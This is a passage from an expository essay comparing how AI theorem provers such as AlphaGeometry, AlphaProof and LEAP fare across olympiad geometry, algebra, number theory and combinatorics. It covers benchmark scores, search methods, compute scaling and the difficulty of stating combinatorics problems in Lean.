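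These changes lowered scores more in combinatorics than in number theory. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 53.0% to 48.0% in combinatorics and from 78.8% to 77.1% in number theory. Grok 4 fell by 5.9 points in combinatorics but rose by 2.6 in number theory. The gap between the two subjects therefore widened from 25.8 to 29.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 16.5 to 25.0 for Grok 4. Part of the measured gap may come from the editing, or from memorised solutions that no longer worked, but most of it was already present on the original problems.

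The difficulty labels are also less reliable than the matching numbers suggest. "IMO-hard" is a wide category, so its combinatorics problems could be harder than its number theory problems. There are no human scores on the 400 problems to check this.

GPT-5 did slightly better in number theory than in algebra, even though the number theory set has more than four times as many hard problems. Either the difficulty labels mean different things in different subjects, or number theory answers are unusually easy for a model to find. The second explanation is plausible because the test doesn't grade proofs, so a model can often try small numbers, spot a pattern and state the answer. Luong and colleagues report that models get many answers right by guessing in this way.

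This also limits what one can conclude about geometry and algebra. GPT-5 scored 74.8% in geometry and 46.4% in combinatorics, but 57 of the 100 geometry problems are at the IMO-easy level or below, against 23 in combinatorics. With only one score per subject, we can't separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty. Geometry and algebra can be compared with each other because they have nearly the same mix of difficulty levels, and 11 of the 13 models did better in geometry. But most olympiad geometry problems ask for a proof, and the benchmark had to favour calculations of angles and lengths, so it doesn't test the kind of proofs that AlphaGeometry2 writes.

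The same paper describes two proof problems below IMO level that models failed to solve. The first, in algebra, is to prove that √a + √b + √c ≥ 3√3(ab + bc + ca) when a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. No model got even partial credit. The second, in combinatorics, is to prove that a sequence of repaintings can't turn one colouring of a ring of 101 stones into another. A solver needs to find a quantity that never changes, here the number of places where white follows blue minus the number where blue follows white, and no model found a relevant one. Models could therefore fail on easier proofs in either subject.

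A second benchmark shows a pattern similar to that of IMO-AnswerBench. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2025) took problems from printed books and magazines to reduce the risk that models had seen them online. Their hard set has 25 problems in each subject. An experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 71.5% in algebra, 75.5% in geometry, 59.0% in number theory and 27.5% in combinatorics. All 28 models tested scored lowest in combinatorics, but they all faced the same 25 combinatorics problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 28 independent results would be. Sun and colleagues also defined "hard" by how much the problems challenged advanced models, so the combinatorics problems could be harder for people too than those in the other subjects.

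Both benchmarks tested models from 2025. The nearest equivalent for 2026 is Cline's test of eight models on that year's IMO, which allows a rough comparison of subjects at similar difficulty. Number theory and combinatorics each had one problem on which the median contestant scored 7 and one on which the median was 0. The eight models together earned 74% of the marks on the number theory pair and 71% on the combinatorics pair. That gap of 3 points compares with about 25 for most 2025 models, but it is based on only four problems, and language models graded the answers.

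## How geometry was reduced to a search a machine can finish

Geometry came first because an olympiad geometry proof splits into two kinds of work that suit a computer. A program can apply fixed rules to draw every conclusion that follows from a figure. If those conclusions don't prove the result, it has to add a new point to the figure. Each new point is a guess, but the program can test it within seconds and then try another.

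*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that brought this method close to the level of IMO gold medallists.

### A language with nine relations

A person first translates each exam problem for AlphaGeometry into a small language that has only nine relations between points. `coll a b c` means that A, B and C lie on one line, and `cyclic a b c d` means that four points lie on one circle. Five more relations cover equal lengths, parallel lines, perpendicular lines, equal angles and equal ratios of lengths. The last two set an angle or a ratio to a fixed value.

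These nine relations are enough to state 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, according to *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025).

The small vocabulary limits how many facts can be stated about a figure. A figure with 10 points has only 120 triples that could lie on a line and 210 sets of four that could lie on a circle. A program that keeps making deductions about those points must eventually run out of new facts.

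### The deduction engine

A deduction engine is a program that applies fixed rules to known facts until no new fact follows. One rule is that if P and Q are on the same side of AB and angles APB and AQB are equal, then A, B, P and Q lie on one circle.

Rules like this don't cover the long sums of angles and ratios that are common in olympiad proofs, so AlphaGeometry's engine has a second part that does algebra. It records the direction s(AB) of each line AB as an angle from a fixed axis. The statement that angle ABC equals angle XYZ then becomes

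s(AB) − s(BC) = s(XY) − s(YZ).

Taking logarithms turns equal ratios into linear equations. For example, AB/CD = EF/GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. The program can then use Gaussian elimination, the standard method of combining linear equations to remove unknowns. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, the program finds that b = d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c.

The two parts take turns. If the rules show that AB is parallel to CD, the algebra gets a new equation, s(AB) = s(CD), and any equalities it finds go back to the rules. The process usually ends after a few seconds, or at most a few minutes, on an ordinary processor.

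Trinh and colleagues tested this engine on 30 IMO problems from 2000 to 2022. Without any added points, it solved 14.

### Where deduction stalls

A simple theorem shows what the engine lacks. Given a triangle ABC with AB = AC, the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal.

1. The engine starts from AB = AC. It finds no proof and stops.
2. A language model proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC.
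3. The engine restarts with two more facts: BD = DC, and B, D and C lie on one line.
4. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share AD. The angles ABD and ACD are therefore equal.
5. D lies on BC, so these are the angles of the original triangle at B and C.

The language model contributes only step 2. If the engine had stalled again, the model would have proposed another point.

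(There is also a proof without a new point, which compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Whether an engine finds it depends on the exact form of its rules. Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024), who rebuilt AlphaGeometry's software in *Newclid*, call the engine highly sensitive to how people formulate both rules and problems.)

AlphaGeometry2, the program's successor, solved problem 4 of the 2024 IMO in the same way and also needed only one new point. In triangle ABC, I is the incentre, the centre of the inner circle, which touches all three sides. K and L are the midpoints of AC and AB, and line AI meets the circle through A, B and C again at P. X and Y lie on BC. The line through X parallel to AC touches the inner circle, and so does the line through Y parallel to AB. The contestant has to prove that the angles KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

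AlphaGeometry2 added the point E on line BI for which AEB is a right angle. The definition of Y makes YIB a right angle too, so triangles ABE and YBI are similar. L is the midpoint of the hypotenuse of triangle AEB, so it is equally far from A and E. P is equally far from I and C, and the angles ALE and IPC both equal the angle ABC, so triangles ALE and IPC are also similar.

The engine uses the ratios in these triangles to show that angles AIK and AIL equal the angles of triangle XPY at Y and X, respectively. AIK and AIL add up to KIL, and the triangle's third angle is YPX, so KIL and YPX add up to 180°.

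Chervonyi and colleagues say that a contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers here. The program solved the problem in 19 seconds, after a person had translated it by hand. Google's Gemini model later translated 33 of 44 IMO geometry problems.

### How large is the search?

A solver can add any number of points, so the number of possible proofs is infinite. But the useful points mostly come from a short list of constructions, such as midpoints, reflections and intersections.

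The options multiply quickly. By a rough count, ten points with no three on a line give 1,125 candidates for a single new point, even without circles: 45 midpoints, 90 reflections of one point through another, 360 feet of perpendiculars and 630 new intersections of lines.

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports an engine that needs 1.75 seconds per IMO problem on average. At that speed, a 64-core computer running one test per core could try all 1,125 candidates in about half a minute. Trying every way of adding two points in a row would take about 14 hours, and three points would take almost four years. Skipping constructions that differ only in their order would shorten these searches. Brute force can therefore find proofs that need one extra point, but proofs that need more require better guesses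 about which points to add.

AlphaGeometry's language model supplies those guesses. The program generates 32 suggestions at a time, keeps up to 512 of the most promising attempts, and extends them for up to 16 rounds. With this search it solved 25 of the 30 problems. When Trinh and colleagues had GPT-4, a general language model, suggest the points instead, the engine solved only 15.

Duan and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that specialised training was essential to this result. Their program also solved 25 of the 30 problems when it added points at random, and their full method, HAGeo, solved 28 without a neural network. HAGeo draws the figure numerically and looks for coincidences, such as three lines meeting at a point or a midpoint lying on a circle, then picks new points from these places. It solved the geometry problems of the 2024 and 2025 IMOs in less than 20 seconds each.

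The comparison with AlphaGeometry somewhat understates the value of its language model, because Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times as fast and can also prove that two differently defined points are the same, which the older engine could not do. Trinh and colleagues had tried human-designed rules for adding points with the older engine and solved only 18 problems. So for most IMO geometry, a good engine seems to matter more than good guesses about which points to add.

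Simple guessing still fails on most of the harder problems. Duan and colleagues collected 409 olympiad problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated from 1 to 7. HAGeo solved 92.5% of those rated below 3, but only 7 of the 43 rated from 5 to 6 and 2 of the 22 rated above 6. AlphaGeometry did worse at every level and solved none of the hardest 22, though it ran with a smaller search than in the original tests.

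Some proofs also use far more new points than a blind search could find. AlphaGeometry2's proof of the seventh geometry problem on the 2009 IMO shortlist adds 13 points. Chervonyi and colleagues had expected the program to fail on it because all the earlier solutions they knew of relied on calculation or inequalities.

### Training theorems from random figures

AlphaGeometry's language model needed many examples of useful new points, but people had written very few geometry proofs in machine-readable form, so Trinh and colleagues had the engine produce the examples.

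The program first draws a random figure, such as a triangle ABC with altitudes BD and CE that cross at H. The engine then deduces everything it can, including that HA is perpendicular to BC. Next, the program traces this fact back through the deductions and keeps only the steps and assumptions the fact depends on.

The proof uses D and E, but the theorem can be stated without them, because H can be defined as the point for which BH is perpendicular to AC and CH is perpendicular to AB. The program therefore moves D and E from the statement into the proof. This gives the language model an example of a proof that adds two points, from which it can learn when such points help.

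Trinh and colleagues started from nearly a billion random sets of assumptions and ran the process on 100,000 processors for three days. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems, of which 9 million had proofs with added points. None of the 30 test problems was among the theorems, so AlphaGeometry can't have solved them by remembering their proofs. A version trained on a fifth of the theorems still solved 21 of the 30.

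AlphaGeometry2 learned from about 300 million theorems. Its random figures were up to twice as large as those used to train the first AlphaGeometry, and its proofs were up to ten times as long. Half of the proofs involved adding points to the figure.

The method works because the same engine generates the problems and guarantees their solutions. Trinh and colleagues list four things the method would need in another subject: formal definitions of the objects, a generator of random assumptions, a deduction engine and a way to trace its conclusions back to the assumptions. They expected the first two to be difficult in combinatorics.

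### From AlphaGeometry to InternGeometry

Four later systems combine a language model with an engine of the same kind. AlphaGeometry2 runs several searches with different models and shares the facts they prove among them. ByteDance's report *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, which was trained on 230 million generated problems. TongGeometry comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and Peking University. Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the newest system, InternGeometry, in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*.

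The table gives results on two sets of past IMO problems. The set of 30 contains only problems that can be stated in AlphaGeometry's language. The set of 50 is meant to contain every IMO geometry problem from 2000 to 2024, with a few split in two.

| System | Source of new points | Solved of 30 (2000–2022) | Solved of 50 (2000–2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 | 14 |
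| AlphaGeometry | Language model | 25 | 27 |
| HAGeo | Simple rules and chance | 28 | Not reported |
| TongGeometry | Language model | 30 | Not reported |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several language models | 30 | 42 |
| Seed-Geometry | Language model | Not reported | 43 |
| InternGeometry | General reasoning model | Not reported | 44 |
| Average gold medallist | | 25.9 | 40.9 |

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 should probably be 24, because Duan and colleagues found that its proof of problem 1 from 2020 relies on an unstated assumption that three points lie on a line. The comparison with medallists is also approximate, because people get partial credit (4 marks out of 7 count as 0.57 of a problem) while a program gets either full credit or none.

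Computers proved geometry theorems long before language models by turning figures into polynomial equations. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined one such method with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine and solved 21 of the 30 problems without a neural network.

Much of AlphaGeometry2's progress came from speed. On 25 IMO problems that the engine can't solve by itself, the old version took about 20 minutes on average to finish its deductions, and the new one took less than 4 seconds. The faster engine can test more of the language model's guesses about which points to add, and the first guess is rarely enough. On 26 problems that require new points, the system solved only 2 using the top guess for each problem. With 32 varied guesses it solved 9, and the rest took a full search.

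TongGeometry solved its 30 test problems in 38 minutes on a computer with one consumer graphics card, according to Peking University's *Chinese AI goes next level in geometry* (2026), a reprint of a newspaper article. It also generated 6.7 billion problems using patterns from 196 past olympiad problems. Its developers submitted ten of the generated problems to two competitions in 2024. A Chinese contest used one, and an American contest shortlisted two others. The developers say that TongGeometry beats the average gold medallist on the 30 test problems, but they do not claim that it is better at geometry in general.

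The systems now solve nearly every problem in the two test sets, so harder problems are more informative. AlphaGeometry2 solved 20 of 30 difficult problems that reached the IMO shortlist but not the exam. On a larger set of 39 hard shortlist problems, ByteDance reports that Seed-Geometry solved 22 and AlphaGeometry2 solved 19, although AlphaGeometry2 had not attempted all of them. Seed-Geometry also solved the 2025 IMO geometry problem in 2 seconds, after a person had translated it into the program's language. By 2025, these programs routinely solved geometry problems of typical IMO difficulty but still failed many of the hardest shortlist problems.

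### Did InternGeometry need far less data?

InternGeometry uses a general reasoning model that calls an engine up to 200 times per attempt. The model can propose intermediate claims as well as new points, and the engine reports which claims it can prove. Without those claims, InternGeometry solved 35 of the 50 problems instead of 44.

Zhao and colleagues say that their system needed only 13,000 training examples, or 0.004% of the 300 million used for AlphaGeometry2. Of these, 7,000 were existing problems that a model translated into a formal language, and the other 6,000 were generated.

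But the examples are not comparable, because InternGeometry's training contains long stretches of reasoning and repeated attempts at the same problem. Zhao and colleagues report 1.91 billion training tokens (the small pieces of text that a language model processes) for InternGeometry and up to 1 trillion for AlphaGeometry2. Measured in tokens, InternGeometry used roughly 500 times less data rather than 23,000 times less.

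Neither count includes the earlier training of the underlying model, InternThinker-32B. That training was for mathematical reasoning and may well have included published solutions to old IMO problems. AlphaGeometry was trained only on random figures, so its results on past problems are more trustworthy.

InternGeometry also uses a lot of compute to solve each problem. It makes up to 256 attempts of up to 200 steps each, for a total of up to 51,200 steps per problem, and an average attempt produces 89,600 tokens. A single AlphaGeometry2 search takes about 16,000 steps with a model a tenth of the size, though the full system runs many searches at once. The claim that InternGeometry uses less data therefore holds only for geometry-specific training. A general reasoning model can replace most of that training, but it still relies on the engine for its proofs.

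### What the language leaves out

AlphaGeometry's nine relations can't describe moving points or equations that add angles or lengths. Problem 4 of the 2024 IMO was out of its reach because it involves a sum of two angles. AlphaGeometry2 added such equations, questions of the form "find the angle", and 11 kinds of statement about movement, such as one point staying on a fixed circle while another moves. It also accepts points defined by three or more conditions. These additions raised the share of IMO geometry problems that can be written in its language from 66% to 88%.

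The remaining 12% involve inequalities, three-dimensional figures, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number n of points. Most of these exclusions follow from the design. Gaussian elimination solves linear equations, so it can't handle inequalities, and the engine needs a definite list of points before it can start.

On these 50 problems, the best systems now fail almost only on those that their formal languages cannot express. AlphaGeometry2 failed on eight, including six that could not be stated in its language. InternGeometry solved the other two but missed the same six. These include problem 1 of 2006, which asks for a proof that one length is at least as great as another, and problem 6 of 2020, which asks for a line that separates n points while staying far enough from all of them. This limit on what systems can solve can shift, since Zhao and colleagues credit Seed-Geometry with solving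 the 2006 problem.

Trinh and colleagues excluded geometric inequalities and combinatorial geometry from their 30 problems. Their results therefore cover only the part of geometry that suits the engine, which makes geometry as a whole look a little easier for machines than it is.

### Why Lean and general models did not share the lead

Lean can in principle express far more than AlphaGeometry's language, but Lean users first have to build the definitions. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), the AlphaProof paper, reports that Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, had gaps in areas such as incircles and congruence that made many olympiad geometry questions impractical even to state. Google DeepMind therefore left problem 4 of the 2024 IMO to AlphaGeometry2. ByteDance built Seed-Geometry for the same reason.

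General language models had no early lead in geometry either. GPT-4 proved none of AlphaGeometry's 30 test problems, and Chervonyi and colleagues reported in early 2025 that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of their 50. Such models solved the IMO geometry problem in July 2025, but the eight that Cline tested in 2026 still lost nearly half the marks on the 2026 geometry problem.

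The engine needs the restricted language, but the language does not seem to be easier for a model to learn. Chervonyi and colleagues translated AlphaGeometry2's training data into ordinary English, trained a model of the same size on it, and got the same results on IMO problems. Both models still worked with the engine. With a short list of relations and a fixed set of points, the engine can deduce everything its rules allow, test a guess in seconds and generate millions of correct proofs for training.

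## Search in algebra, number theory and combinatorics

Outside geometry, a program cannot deduce everything that follows from an olympiad problem, because a statement about functions or whole numbers has infinitely many consequences. The program has to choose which ones to pursue. According to the search-space explanation, AI systems reached olympiad level sooner in subjects whose problems require fewer such choices.

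*Thoughts on the present and future of AI and problem solving* (2024), by a former olympiad contestant, gives a detailed version of this view, ranking the subjects by how mechanical they are. Geometry comes first because a contestant can put coordinates on almost any figure, turn each condition into an equation and calculate. Inequalities come next because they have so many routine methods that forum users wrote at least three private programs to solve them semi-automatically. The rest of algebra and number theory more often needs a construction or a lemma that isn't obvious. Combinatorics comes last because its search space is "barely organized".

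The essay backs part of this ranking with a theorem. An algorithm can in principle settle every statement in Alfred Tarski's formal version of Euclidean geometry, although it is far too slow to be useful, while no algorithm can do the same for statements about the natural numbers. This contrast probably matters less than it seems, because the IMO jury picks problems with proofs short enough for an exam, and a prover only has to find one such proof. The essay appeared three days after Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof's results, so the ranking isn't a clean prediction, although the author says it is much older.

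### How AlphaProof looks for a proof

AlphaProof treats a proof as a one-player game. The position is the current goal, which consists of the statement still to be proved and the known facts. A move is a tactic, a Lean command that changes the goal. For example, if the goal is to prove that n² + n is even for every natural number n, the induction tactic replaces it with two smaller goals, the case n = 0 and the step from n to n + 1. AlphaProof wins when no goals are left, so it must prove both.

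A neural network with 3 billion parameters proposes six tactics at a time and estimates how promising each partial proof is. A tree search uses these estimates to decide which partial proofs to extend. The method comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Good estimates are essential because six choices at every step allow about 60 million sequences of ten tactics.

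The network first learned from 300 billion tokens of general training data and 300,000 examples of a goal and a tactic from Mathlib. Much more practice was needed, so Google DeepMind had a Gemini model translate about a million problems into Lean. AlphaProof then went through the following loop:

1. It picks a formal statement and tries to prove it or, half of the time, to disprove it. Disproofs are useful because a mistranslated problem may be false.
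2. It searches for a proof, starting with a budget of 250 simulations, the single passes that extend the search tree.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, the network trains on it and becomes more likely to propose the tactics that worked.
4. If the attempt fails, the next attempt at that statement gets a budget 17% larger, up to a limit of 16,000 simulations.

A statement reaches the limit after 27 failures. If the network never solves a problem, it has no successful proof to learn from, even if it comes close.

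Test-time reinforcement learning is meant to get around this. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how AlphaProof generates millions of variants of the problem it is trying to solve and trains on them during the attempt. A variant might restrict a claim to even numbers. Some variants are easy enough to prove, and the tactics that work on them may also help with the original. AlphaProof initially limits the search on a variant to 125 simulations and doubles that limit after each failure.

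### An inequality that Lean's tactics can finish

Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO shows how much work a single move can do. The numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the contestant has to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof, from the supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, has only two main steps. It starts with a theorem from Mathlib, the weighted inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. With a, b, c and d as both the numbers and their weights, the theorem gives

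aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

The variables are no longer exponents, and it is enough to prove that (a + 2b + 3c + 4d)(a² + b² + c² + d²) < 1. AlphaProof proves this with nlinarith, a built-in tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and checks whether some combination of the results proves the goal. AlphaProof gives the tactic a few hints, including the cubes of a − b, b − c and c − d.

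A contestant would have to work out the second step by hand, but AlphaProof only had to choose a standard theorem, the right weights and some useful hints. The search was short because Lean's developers had already automated this kind of algebra.

Mathlib can narrow the search in number theory too. In *Do AI Models Struggle with Combinatorics?* (Chang, 2025), a discussion on a forum for Lean users, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard says that a prover working on greatest common divisors can draw on many existing theorems about them. He suggests that it might have to generate every idea itself in the snail problem of 2024.

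### Two hard problems from 2024

In the same discussion, David Wärn compares problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, a functional equation that AlphaProof solved, with problem 3, a self-counting sequence that it did not solve. He says he is not an expert, but his comparison is the clearest statement of the search-space explanation.

Wärn points out that the steps in problem 6 all look alike. Each is roughly of the form "for all x, y, if A = B then C = D", where A, B, C and D are short expressions in x, y, f, plus and minus. For every x and y, at least one of the problem's two equations holds:

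f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

If y = x, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x), so this must be true for every x. Now suppose that f(a) = f(b) = c. Setting x = a and y = b gives either f(a + c) = b + c or f(b + c) = a + c. But f(a + c) = a + c and f(b + c) = b + c by the previous result, so a = b in either case. Therefore f never takes the same value twice.

This is the start of a long proof, but every step so far is a substitution or a comparison of two equations. A program can try many such steps quickly. AlphaProof's full proof seems to consist largely of them, applying the equation repeatedly through a long list of cases.

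Problem 3 is different because the most useful idea doesn't appear in the statement. Each new term counts how often the previous one has appeared, so a sequence that starts with 1, 2 continues

1, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 4, 2, 5, 1, 5, 2, 6, …

From the seventh term on, the terms in odd positions are 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. The contestant has to prove that such a cycle always appears in the odd or the even positions.

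The large numbers keep growing, so the sequence never repeats, and the solver has to find something related to it that does. In this example it is enough to track the latest small number and the difference between the counts of 1s and 2s so far. At each 1, the two counts are equal. The next term is that count, and because both 1 and 2 have appeared that many times, the term after it is 2. Now 2 has appeared once more than 1, so only 2 has reached the next count, and the next small term is 1 again.

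Mathematicians call such a record a state. If each state determines the next one and there are only finitely many, a state must eventually recur, and everything after it repeats. For the general problem, the solver has to define a suitable state and prove that the differences between the counts stay bounded.

A Lean prover would have to find this definition among a huge number of possible ones. A definition could record the last two terms, all the counts so far, or the remainders of those counts. Wärn adds that checking whether a definition is the right one takes a lot of work. A geometry program can test a new point within seconds, but a bad definition may fail only after a long series of lemmas.

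Wärn slightly overstates how constrained problem 6 is. A full solution also needs an example of a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two different values. One such function is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down to a whole number. AlphaProof therefore had to construct an object in the algebra problem too, though a short formula was enough.

AlphaProof's search did not have to produce the final answers. The Lean statement of problem 6, reproduced in the LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard solving International*, already contains the answer, 2. According to a passage from the AlphaProof paper in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for each problem that required one, and the right answer was always among them, including for the snail problem. AlphaProof failed on that problem because it could not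 prove that three attempts are enough and two are not.

Some combinatorics problems do have an obvious object to try. One of AlphaProof's published proofs is for a problem from the Putnam, a North American competition for undergraduates. The problem is to show that, for any five points on a sphere, some closed hemisphere (one that includes its edge) contains at least four of them. AlphaProof takes a plane through the sphere's centre and two of the points. Those two points lie on the edge of both hemispheres, and at least two of the other three must lie in the same hemisphere, which then contains at least four. The plane comes from a standard theorem of linear algebra in Mathlib, so the search for it was much narrower than the search for a state in problem 3.

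### What more computing power bought

If combinatorics problems leave far more choices open, extra computing power should help less with them. The supplement to the AlphaProof paper has the results needed to check this. The table shows the share of problems solved in formal-imo, a collection of past IMO problems written in Lean. A TPU-day is one day of computing on a single TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

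| Computing power per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, tree search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours, tree search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 TPU-days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days, with test-time reinforcement learning | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

In the last row, AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computing power as in the first. Even then, it solved a smaller share of the combinatorics problems than it had solved in algebra or number theory within 2 TPU-minutes.

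How much less combinatorics gained depends on the measure.

| Gain from 2 TPU-minutes to 500 TPU-days | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 27.8 | 37.1 | 9.1 |
| Final rate divided by first rate | 1.62 | 1.96 | 1.81 |
| Gain as a share of the problems unsolved at first | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Rise in log-odds | 1.18 | 1.60 | 0.70 |

Most of the difference between algebra and combinatorics does not show in the ratios, which are similar. Algebra started at 44.8%, so its rate could have risen by a factor of at most 2.2. The combinatorics rate could have risen almost ninefold, but it did not double.

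Percentage points have the opposite problem, because a subject full of very hard problems would gain few points whatever the cause of the improvement. A fairer compromise is to use log-odds, which are ln(p / (1 − p)) for a success rate p. If extra computing power made every problem easier by the same amount, two subjects that differed only in average difficulty would show roughly the same rise in log-odds. On this measure, combinatorics rose about 60% as much as algebra and 44% as much as number theory. If it had risen as much as algebra, its success rate would have reached 29% instead of 20.3%.

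That difference may amount to only about seven problems. The smallest number of combinatorics problems that fits both of the two highest solve rates is 74, with 13 and 15 solved. If 74 is right, AlphaProof solved two more problems when the search increased from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem. At that pace, it would need 11 more tenfold increases to solve half the problems. This extrapolation is very rough, but it suggests that running the same search for longer was not a practical way to close the gap.

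Number theory gained most from a longer tree search, 22.7 points between the first two rows. Algebra's largest gain, 14.8 points, came with test-time reinforcement learning. That step also used 100 times as much computing power, so the gain can't be due to the method alone. Combinatorics gained no more than 4.1 points at any step. One possible reason is that variants of a combinatorics problem often need the same missing definition as the original, so AlphaProof can't prove the variants either.

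These results fit the search-space explanation, but they also fit others. The table doesn't control for difficulty, whereas the comparison of number theory and combinatorics on IMO-AnswerBench nearly did. If the combinatorics set consists of a few easy problems and many extremely hard ones, its log-odds will barely change, regardless of why the hard ones are difficult. Combinatorics could also be harder to express in Lean, or Mathlib could contain fewer theorems that help with it.

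### Newer provers and the same gap

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports results by subject for several newer systems. The paper's own system, also called LEAP, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model that was not specially trained for Lean. The model first tries to prove the goal directly. If that fails, it writes a plan that splits the goal into lemmas, and Lean checks that the lemmas imply the goal. LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way and stores every proved lemma in a shared memory so that other plans can use it.

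The benchmark's Basic set goes up to medium IMO problems, and its Advanced set goes up to the hardest. The table gives the number of problems solved outside geometry. Numina-Lean-Agent is a general coding agent, run here mainly on Claude Opus 4.5, and Hilbert combines Gemini with a specialised Lean prover.

| System | Basic: algebra (of 8) | Basic: number theory (of 8) | Basic: combinatorics (of 8) | Advanced: algebra (of 8) | Advanced: number theory (of 6) | Advanced: combinatorics (of 8) |
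|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Aristotle | 6 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| LEAP | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

LEAP solved every Advanced problem in algebra and number theory but only a quarter of those in combinatorics. If its six failures had fallen at random among these 22 problems, the chance of all six being in combinatorics would be about 1 in 2,700, so luck is a poor explanation. However, the benchmark doesn't match difficulty between subjects within the Advanced set, so the combinatorics problems may have been harder.

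The three strongest systems show no such gap on the Basic set, where they solved all eight combinatorics problems. Search in Lean can therefore solve at least some combinatorics problems. The search-space explanation holds only if the number of choices grows faster with difficulty in combinatorics than in algebra. Wärn's example makes this plausible, since a hard problem may need a new definition where an easy one needs only a direct argument, but nobody has measured it.

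Kung and colleagues also tested LEAP without the shared memory. On the Advanced set, the memory raised the number of algebra problems solved from 6 to 8 and number theory problems from 4 to 6, but combinatorics stayed at 2. On the easier combinatorics problems in the Basic set, it raised the score from 6 to 8. Reusing lemmas helps a prover that finds useful ones, and LEAP may not have found them in the hard combinatorics problems.

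The size of a subject's search space depends partly on the tools a prover uses, as geometry shows. Geometry is the worst subject for these provers in Lean. LEAP solved only 1 of 6 Basic and 1 of 8 Advanced geometry problems because it had to work in Lean without a special geometry engine.

LEAP, Numina-Lean-Agent and a system from Axiom Math all solved the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam. All three took longest on A5, a problem about counting permutations, which took up more than half of Numina-Lean-Agent's total time. LEAP normally has a language model review each plan and reject lemmas that don't make the problem easier. Without this review, it failed to solve A5 in eight attempts. In one attempt, it rewrote a goal using the underlying definitions, then reversed the change and proposed the original goal as a new lemma. Lean accepted the plan because it was logically valid, even though it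 made no progress.

LEAP has also completed a long combinatorial proof using ideas supplied by people. Donald Knuth had asked whether the links of a certain directed network can be divided into three cycles that each visit every point. For one part of the proof, mathematicians gave LEAP about 20 pages of argument, including the rules for building the cycles. LEAP broke this into lemmas and wrote more than 5,000 lines of Lean. This is only one case, but it suggests that finding the right objects can be harder than checking the many steps that follow.

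## Whether combinatorics is harder to write in a formal language

A Lean prover can start only after someone has stated the problem formally. According to the formalization explanation, combinatorics problems are awkward to state in Lean and their proofs become much longer when written in it, so formal systems fall behind in combinatorics even when the mathematics is no harder.

Kevin Buzzard gives the simplest version of this argument in the forum discussion that Chang started. He says a number theory question usually has one natural Lean statement, but for a question about a creature crossing a board of hidden obstacles, the writer must first make design decisions, some of which can make the proof far more inconvenient. The mathematician Joseph Myers adds that AlphaProof's format made this worse because the whole problem had to fit into a single theorem, with no separate definitions.

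### The snail problem in Lean

Myers's own guide to writing such statements, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, has a number theory example that shows how short they can be. The task is to find every n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. Slightly condensed, the set in question is

`{n : ℕ | ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a * b * c ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n}`

Lean and Mathlib already define every symbol in this line, so the writer has almost nothing to decide. The proof can still be hard, since proving that the set is {1, 2} means proving Fermat's Last Theorem. AlphaProof received problem 1 of the 2024 IMO in a similar one-line form, as a member of its team confirmed in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024).

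The snail problem needs much more preparation. The board has 2024 rows and 2023 columns. Every row except the first and last contains exactly one monster, and no column contains more than one. Myers's Lean version, which appears in Compfiles' *Imo2024P5*, makes eleven definitions before it reaches the theorem. In outline, they are:

1. A cell is a pair of numbers, one for the row and one for the column.
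2. A placement of the monsters assigns a column to every row except the first and last, and never uses the same column twice.
3. Two cells are adjacent if the difference between their row numbers and the difference between their column numbers add up to 1.
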